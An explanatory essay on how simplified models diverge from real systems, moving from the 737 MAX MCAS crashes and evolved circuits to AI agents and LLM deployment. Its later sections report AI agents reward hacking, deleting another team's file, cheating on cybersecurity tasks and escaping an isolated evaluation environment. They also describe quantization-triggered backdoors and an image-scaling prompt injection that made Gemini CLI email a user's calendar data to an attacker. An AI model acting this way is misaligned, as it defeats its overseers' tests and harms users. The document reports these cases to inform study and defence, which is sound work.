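Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds and then follow the right procedure. The analysis assigned no probability to human error, even though it relied on pilots to prevent an accident. Its conclusion depended on this assumption about pilots, which, like the assumption that hid the bug in SP1, nobody had adequately checked.

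The captain of flight 610 pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but he didn't use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. At the second activation, he took eight seconds to use them. The KNKT points out that the pilots were reacting to the growing force on the column, since they did not know about MCAS. The solution was to switch off power to the stabiliser's motor with two cut-out switches, which the crew of flight 610 never did. The crew on the previous night did so after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations, and they had a third pilot in the cockpit who warned them that the aircraft was diving.

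Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, which they had learned to handle. In a typical runaway, the stabiliser moves continuously, but MCAS stopped moving it after a few seconds and whenever the pilots used the switches. The faulty sensor also corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings and triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheels turning beside the pilots' seats.

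These warnings led the crew of flight 610 to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. While the first officer looked for and read it, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed over control without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The cockpit shows the stabiliser's position in units, from 0 (fully nose-down) to 17, with 4 as neutral. It stood at 5.4 when MCAS first activated after the first officer took control.

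| Time (UTC) | MCAS moved the nose down for | Recorded position | First officer then trimmed up for | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second | Not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 1 second, then 4 | 65 pounds |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds | 82 pounds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds | 93 pounds |

The force later reached 103 pounds. US rules allow a maximum of 75 pounds, and only for a short time with both hands.

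After this crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the repeated nose-down movements to the flight manual. The FAA also told pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off. The crew of Ethiopian 302 switched off the motor less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but by then the stabiliser was tilted too far down. The procedure relied on pilots turning the trim wheel by hand, but the crew found that this did not work.

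The flight recorder shows two short electrical trim movements about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the pilots had turned the trim motor back on. MCAS activated five seconds later. It moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The pilots pulled back on the controls with up to 110 pounds of force but could not raise the nose. They had been given a better description of the malfunction, but the recommended recovery depended on a step they could not carry out.

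### Disagreement over the causes

The KNKT listed nine contributing factors, several of them outside Boeing. A repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had probably miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor by about 21°. Engineers in Denpasar installed it, and a proper test should have revealed the error. The investigators could not confirm that anyone had done the test properly, and photographs offered as evidence showed a different aircraft. The captain of the previous night's flight did not record the stick shaker or the use of the cut-out switches in the maintenance log. The KNKT also criticised the crew of flight 610 for poor communication and for difficulty with checklists, which had already appeared during training.

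Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS and the faulty sensor data as the probable cause of the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the Ethiopian report had left them out. The NTSB (2023) raised further objections and said the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. French investigators made similar criticisms. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, it has long been accepted that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the crash, but some of those involved believe pilot performance played an even greater role.

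Better maintenance or flying might well have prevented either crash. That does not justify the design, which was supposed to be safe with an average crew. None of the three crews that faced the malfunction responded as Boeing had assumed. But the NTSB is right that investigators should study what the pilots did, because it teaches engineers what they can expect of a crew.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the crashes, put more emphasis on the organisations. Its majority staff blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", as quoted in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) also lists production pressures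 and a culture of concealment among the report's main factors.

### Changes to the aircraft and the law

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. Boeing says the redesigned MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots can't override it with the control column. If the sensors disagree, the computer can't determine which one is right, so it leaves MCAS off. Without MCAS, the aircraft handles slightly worse near a stall, but this is much less dangerous than repeated nose-down commands.

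Boeing also rewrote the manuals and training. When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing had designed MCAS partly to avoid that requirement.

In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considered a bill to reform aircraft certification (*Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*, 2020). Congress passed a version that December as the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must also approve the individual company employees who do certification work on its behalf.

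### Two theories of system accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are practically inevitable in systems whose parts interact in hidden ways and leave people little time to intervene. He distinguished these "system accidents" from those in which a part fails and the consequences follow a sequence designers could have anticipated.

The MAX crashes have features of both. Nobody had tested how pilots would cope with the stick shaker, false airspeed readings and repeated MCAS activations all at once. But the path from one bad sensor to a nose-down command was short, and a standard analysis could have found it. The crashes were therefore more preventable than Perrow's theory suggests.

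The engineer Nancy Leveson's account in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) fits better. She treats accidents as failures of control. A pilot or a computer controls an aircraft using a model of it, and can do harm if the model is wrong, even when the equipment works as designed. MCAS followed its specification in both crashes, but it acted on a false angle of attack. The Lion Air pilots' model did not include MCAS, and some FAA specialists may still have had the 0.6° version in mind.

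A wrong model is easy to find after any accident, so the theory is more useful if engineers apply it during design. In Leveson's method, they consider what would happen if each command came at the wrong time, lasted too long or was repeated. Boeing's staff had considered repeated commands but dismissed the danger because of an untested assumption about pilots. The NTSB has recommended that manufacturers consider every alarm a fault could trigger when they predict how pilots will respond, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking those predictions.

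## Evolved circuits and AI agents: search that finds unmodelled details

In the 737 MAX crashes, a broken sensor exposed the missing detail by accident. An automatic search can also find such details, even if nobody intends an attack. Engineers design circuits and train AI models with optimisers, processes that search for whatever scores highest on a measure. An optimiser compares only scores, so if a detail that the engineers left out of their description raises the score, designs that depend on it will tend to win.

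### Evolving a circuit on a real chip

In the best-known example, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit that distinguishes a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells that software can configure and connect. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. Each cell had 18 bits of settings, so 1,800 bits described a circuit. The number of possible circuits, 2^1800, has 542 digits.

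The task would be easy with a clock or a timing component, but Thompson provided neither. A cell reacts to its inputs within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought 100 cells could not do the task.

The search worked as follows.

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage.
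3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by recombining and mutating existing strings, with high scorers more likely to be parents.
4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

Apart from some calibration, the score was proportional to

|V₁ − V₁₀|,

where V₁ and V₁₀ are the average output voltages during the two tones. A circuit with a constant output scores zero. So does one that merely copies its input, because either tone spends half its time high and half low.

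The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations the best one was basically copying its input, and after 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. By about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Earlier circuits had produced waveforms that Thompson said "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

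They look absurd because digital designers treat each cell as a logic gate that produces a 0 or a 1. A cell is really an amplifier made of a few transistors, and it behaves like a logic gate only if the designer follows certain rules, such as giving signals time to settle before they feed back into the circuit. Thompson's score did not reward following these rules. Like the counter wire at 2.5 volts, the chip could enter states that the digital description does not cover, and circuits that used those states well survived.

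### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson next tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every connection that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half the circuit. A program then picked cells at random and held each one's output at 0 or 1, undoing the change if the circuit performed worse. Thompson also had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, because some cells had effects too small for the program to detect. After this process, 32 cells remained.

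Several of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. According to the chip's circuit diagram, they could not affect the result, but holding their values constant made the circuit perform worse. For some cells, this caused only a few stray pulses or a short delay, but for one it severely degraded performance, even though no other cell used the value it computed.

Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The timing seems to have relied on another property missing from the diagram. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) mentions parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store a small amount of charge, as a possible explanation.

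### A different temperature and a different part of the chip

The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on physical properties that change with temperature. During evolution the chip's case had stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C. Thompson heated it to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit made occasional errors on the 10-kilohertz tone when hot and on the 1-kilohertz tone when cold.

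Thompson reported that the circuit worked perfectly over the whole 10°C range that the population had been exposed to, so it was less fragile than some retellings suggest. For example, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) say in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes, that it worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory.

Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, evolution restored perfect performance in the new corner. The circuit also worked less well on another chip of the same model. Both chips matched the manufacturer's description, but no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances.

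### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Unlike Thompson's circuit, some circuits in an experiment by Paul Layzell scored well without doing the job they were selected for. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The circuits could use ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, but no capacitors.

A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so a score based only on oscillation would have given evolution nothing to select at the start. So Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

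Some other circuits scored highly but did not oscillate stably when Layzell examined them. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The test lasted only 2 milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, connected to an open switch that should have carried no signal. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage also rose when someone's hand came near.

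Even some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. After Layzell reloaded them, they worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In an earlier experiment, circuits had worked only when connected to the oscilloscope measuring them, because current flowed through it to ground.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio. Programmers must decide in advance which parts of the environment to simulate, and nobody simulating an oscillator would include radio waves from the computer next to it. When Bird and Layzell simulated one of the successful oscillators with all the parasitic capacitance they expected, it did not work.

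### Flaws in simulators

A simulator leaves out radio waves, but it is a program running on a real computer, so it has unmodelled details of its own. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop a plane after it lands on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot.

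Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Lehman and colleagues explain that these solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed, as the file size did in Lean's runtime, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. A real landing with that much force would have been a disaster.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated soft robots made of small cells. Their simulator calculated motion in short time steps and, to save computation, used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. A robot part moving at 1 metre per second travels 1 millimetre in a 1-millisecond step but 5 centimetres in a 50-millisecond step, which may put it below the floor before the program checks for a collision. The simulator then pushed it back up with a strong force. Evolution produced robots with very few cells that repeatedly sank into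 the ground, bounced out and vibrated their way across the floor.

### Why searches find omitted details

Human designers can't calculate how every piece of metal and silicon in a chip affects every other piece. Instead, according to Thompson, they divide the system into parts, restrict how the parts may interact, and repeat this at each level of abstraction. These restrictions keep a design within the range where its simplified description is accurate. An evolutionary search changes the design and measures the result, so it doesn't need the description, and its designs can fall outside that range.

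A search also finds rare flaws far more reliably than ordinary testing. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs, each with a true quality between 0 and 10. A simulator scores 999 of them correctly but gives the last one 50 by mistake. An engineer who tests ten designs at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. A search that tries all 1,000 and picks the highest-scoring design will always pick the one with the wrong score. Real searches try only a fraction of the possibilities, but they concentrate on whatever has scored well so far, so a small error in a design's favour can lead them towards a larger error.

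Whether this is a problem depends on whether the omitted detail is in the physical system or only in the simulator. Thompson's circuit relied on details of the physical chip, so it worked in reality, though only on that chip and within a certain temperature range. Feldt's brakes relied on a detail of the simulator and would not have worked outside it.

### Varying the conditions

The usual remedy is to test each design under several conditions and score it on all of them. Thompson planned to use about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would do badly on the others. Testing the chips in parallel would take no longer than testing one.

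Which circuit wins depends on how the results from different chips are combined. A circuit that works perfectly on nine chips and fails completely on the tenth scores 90% on average, which may be enough to win. Scoring each circuit by its worst result prevents this, but it makes early progress harder because most early circuits will fail on at least one chip.

Varying the conditions also works only for conditions that somebody thinks of. Layzell, for example, would have had to think of switching the soldering iron on and off. Thompson acknowledged that testing every combination would be impossible, but he expected evolution to find general solutions more easily than specialised ones. Bird and Layzell also point out that restricting evolution makes circuits easier to understand but gives up some of the advantages of unconventional designs.

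Correcting the simulator has similar limits. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own well-tested model. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search violated a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

An experiment by Charles Ofria shows how a search can get past a test meant to block it. Ofria was studying small programs that copied themselves and mutated, and he wanted to stop them from copying themselves faster. The system tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent, but copying speeds still rose. The test always used the same inputs, and mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs survived.

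Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but it favoured mutants that used their speed-up only some of the time. A mutant that used it half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, measuring the programs in their normal environment, and removing any that outpaced their ancestors.

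### AI agents scored by software

Developers often use another program to score AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and writing code. An agent reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, so it can reinforce reward hacking.

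Researchers had seen this in software before language models became capable programmers. The GenProg system repaired faulty programs by evolving them until they passed a set of tests. Lehman and colleagues describe one case in which the tests checked that a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave every program a perfect score.

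In 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write faster programs for NVIDIA graphics cards. Part of the reported speed-up came from a flaw in the test harness, the software that runs and scores the programs. The flaw let some programs avoid the correctness check. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported the same year that leading models were reward hacking in its own tests. One model, asked to make a program faster, wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring software had already calculated. Proof checkers can be exploited in the same way, as the Collatz "disproof" showed.

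### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan publishes a comparison of 20 models that, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

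The table gives some of the results as of early December 2026. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
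| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing who developed a model is little help in predicting how often it cheats. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as one that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. The rates also apply only to Gray Swan's scenarios and don't predict how often a model will cheat in someone's daily work.

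All five models in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

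The measured rate of cheating depends heavily on how researchers look for it. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. When not warned against cheating, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% legitimately. More than a third of the passes therefore involved cheating, such as finding published solutions online or reading answers from the testing software's files. NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

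These figures are not directly comparable because one is a share of passes and the other a share of all logs. But even as a share of all runs, cheated passes made up about 15% in the Dreadnode study, so a large gap remains. Different models may explain part of it. NIST also used old logs that researchers had collected for other purposes, and warned that its review tool could miss cases. AISI similarly calls its results lower bounds because it relied on a language model to spot cheating.

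### Forbidding shortcuts and closing them off

Unlike Thompson's circuits, AI agents can be told what not to do. Kouremetis tested two warnings. One told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search the internet for solutions. The other listed forbidden actions and said that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But even with the stricter warning, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and a warning increased the cheating rate in four models. The method of cheating also changed, from searching the web to probing the testing software.

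This makes it harder to rule out intent than it was with Thompson's chip, because a string of bits can't intend anything, while an agent that breaks a rule has the rule in its instructions. The agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence either way, and so is its written reasoning, since training can change what a model writes there. Developers need to prevent the behaviour whether or not it is intended. InternetUA cites August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

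Developers can also remove the opportunity by correcting the scoring software and isolating the agent from everything it does not need. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or forbidding certain actions eventually made GenProg produce properly repaired programs. But developers can block only the ways out that they know about. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had got out of a supposedly highly isolated evaluation environment through a software path that the environment permitted.

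## Neural networks as tested and as run

Developers decide whether to release an AI model largely by testing it. They usually speak of "the model" as a mathematical function, determined by its weights, that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word. But users deal with a system in which software converts their text or pictures into numbers, a processor does rounded arithmetic on weights that may be compressed, and a server sends the answer over a network. A Rowhammer attack can make this system differ from the function by flipping a bit in a weight, but the two can also differ when the hardware works properly.

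### Rounded arithmetic

Computers usually do a neural network's arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1004 becomes 1000 and 1008 becomes 1010, so the result of an addition can depend on the order:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

Real formats keep a different number of digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results.

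These tiny differences can change what a language model writes. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different token.

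Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but someone who ran the prompt ten times would have had about a 92% chance of never seeing "New York City" at that point.

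Thinking Machines found that a language model can answer the same prompt differently depending on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor can add up whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of addition and can change the answer. The content of other users' requests does not affect it. Many engineers had blamed the parallel cores, which may finish their work in a different order each time, but the operations that the model uses to produce text give identical results when repeated on identical data.

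Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a test with a smaller model, the rewritten operations slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42.

Rounding can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates answers and another trains the model on them. Because of rounding, the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model's scores collapsed partway through training. Training ran smoothly when the researchers corrected for the difference or made the two programs agree exactly.

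### Faults in the software that serves a model

In August 2025, users of Claude models began to report worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September, traces the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the models, whose weights had not changed.

A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing.

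A wrong setting on another group of servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few people who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters mid-answer.

The remaining fault involved a compiler. Claude's software calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or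 after it and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases did not catch these problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few wrong tokens may not lower a benchmark score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. The postmortem gives no evidence that the faults made Claude less safe, but a safety test on a correctly configured server would have missed any such effect.

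### Quantized weights

People who run a model on their own computer often quantize it first, or download a version that someone else has quantized. If a format can store only multiples of 0.25, every weight between 0.375 and 0.625 rounds to 0.5, and nobody can tell from the stored value whether the original was 0.38 or 0.62.

The rounding can change a decision. Imagine two toy models that refuse a request if the sum of two weights is below 0.9.

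| Version | Weights | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A at full precision | 0.38 and 0.40 | 0.78 | Refuses |
| Model B at full precision | 0.60 and 0.62 | 1.22 | Complies |
| Either model after quantization | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | Complies |

A test of model A at full precision would correctly find that it refuses, but its quantized version complies. Engineers reason about processors and memory chips using a simplified description of a more detailed real system, whereas with quantization, developers may test the detailed version while users run the simplified one. Quantization methods are designed to keep the numbers close to the originals, and *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that this goal does not reveal when a model's behaviour gets worse.

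Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, the quality of the answers improved or stayed within two percentage points of the original, while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, the quality score rose by 8.5 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In formats with about five bits or more, refusal rates changed by less than three points.

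Kadadekar's largest models had only about 7 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the largest systems. The results may also depend on the other AI models that judged the answers. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 4-bit quantization largely preserved trustworthiness. The effect also varies between kinds of behaviour. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), 4-bit quantization made a model deceive more often and fulfil more unsafe requests, though the model still followed ordinary instructions reliably.

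Developers can also quantize the KV cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for the text so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts.

| Model | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
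| DeepSeek 7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

The totals hide changes in individual answers. At 4 bits, Mistral's refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points, but the model complied with 20.2% of the prompts it had previously refused, so it must have started refusing other prompts that it used to answer.

Rounding a model's weights, as quantization does, can undo training. If developers make a model forget something by moving a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, both values round to 0.5 in the quantized model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ* cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which quantization restored up to 83% of the information that models had supposedly forgotten.

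### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Kadadekar's models became less safe by accident, but someone could also cause this deliberately. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed that a model can pass checks at full precision and misbehave once a user quantizes it. Many full-precision models round to the same quantized one, so some of them can behave well even if the quantized version does not. An attacker could publish such a model on a site like Hugging Face, where its good test results would attract users.

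One model prepared for the attack wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision, compared with 70.5% for the original model. After 8-bit quantization, it did so 2.8% of the time. Other quantized models refused up to 39% of ordinary requests or mentioned McDonald's in up to 75% of their answers. Scores on general benchmarks changed much less, so a public leaderboard would probably not have revealed the attack.

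That work covered simple rounding methods. Many people instead use GGUF, a family of formats whose more complex methods adjust the rounding to each group of weights. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended the attack to nine GGUF formats and concluded that complexity alone is not a defence. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM* describes an attack in which the attacker supplies only an adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts a model. The user can start from a trustworthy model and still end up with one that misbehaves.

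A simple defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before rounding them, which can change the stored values that some of them round to. Egashira and colleagues tried this on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that they had prepared to write insecure code after quantization.

| Size of the noise | Secure code after 8-bit quantization | Score on a programming test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
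| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

The right amount of noise differs between models. The 2025 study found that 0.001 worked best for one Qwen model but noticeably reduced the abilities of Llama 3.1 8B, which needed only 0.0001. Users who don't know whether or how a model is malicious can't easily tell when they have added enough.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes a repair that does not require this knowledge. The method runs harmless text through the quantized model, compares each part's output with what the full-precision part would produce from the same input, and adds a correction for the largest differences. In one attacked model, quantization had raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 3.8% to 82.9%. The full correction lowered it to 3.8%, and a compact version that needs about 3% more memory lowered it to 5.3%.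 The method also worked against a newer attack that plants a few extreme weights, which earlier defences mostly failed to stop. It requires a copy of the full-precision model, and that copy must behave well.

Egashira and colleagues also recommend that users and model-sharing sites test the quantized version itself. Such testing can detect accidental damage as well as attacks, but only the kinds of misbehaviour it checks for.

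### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each token with its number, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. The list for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had 50,257 entries, according to *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023). Rumbelow and Watkins were grouping these tokens by similarity when they noticed some odd ones near the centre of the whole set.

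Prompts containing these "glitch tokens" made the models behave strangely. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, named after one of the tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) report that one model reliably insulted Watkins, and that many of the tokens produced varying answers even at temperature zero. A reader's comment on the piece linked several of the tokens to a list of the most active members of a Reddit forum where people count upwards together.

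According to Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp*, glitch tokens arise because developers create the tokenizer separately from training the model. A string can be common enough in one collection of text to get its own token, but almost absent from the text used to train the model. The model accepts the token as valid input without having learned what to do with it. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include such strings, but an attacker can look for them.

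ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed by 14 February 2023. Land and Bartolo later developed an automatic search that examines the tokenizer and the model's weights, then tests suspicious tokens in prompts. Developers can use it to find these tokens before releasing a model.

### Pictures that change on the way to the model

Many AI systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. The simplest method keeps some pixels and discards the rest. If it keeps every fourth pixel in each direction, the model receives only one pixel in 16. Someone who controls those pixels can therefore make the small picture look very different from the large one. More elaborate methods blend neighbouring pixels, but some pixels still count for more than others.

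Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the company used this to hide written instructions that became legible only when the image was shrunk. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The model followed the hidden instructions and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker.

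The demonstration relied on a configuration that let the assistant use outside tools without asking the user. But the hidden text also reached the model through Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products. One of them, Vertex AI Studio, showed the user the original picture while the model worked from the shrunken one. Trail of Bits first submitted test patterns, such as checkerboards and circles, to work out how each system shrank pictures.

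Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users exactly what the model will receive. The strongest defence, it says, is to design systems so that text in an image can't trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval. That would also limit the damage from instructions hidden in other ways.

### Topics revealed by encrypted traffic

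Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. TLS, the standard encryption for websites, hides the content of each piece but not its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

If the constant is 20 bytes, a three-letter token produces a 23-byte message and an eight-letter token produces a 28-byte one. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises a study in which Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

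In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used the sizes and timing of messages to detect conversations about a chosen topic, even with some services that send several tokens together. They sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone.

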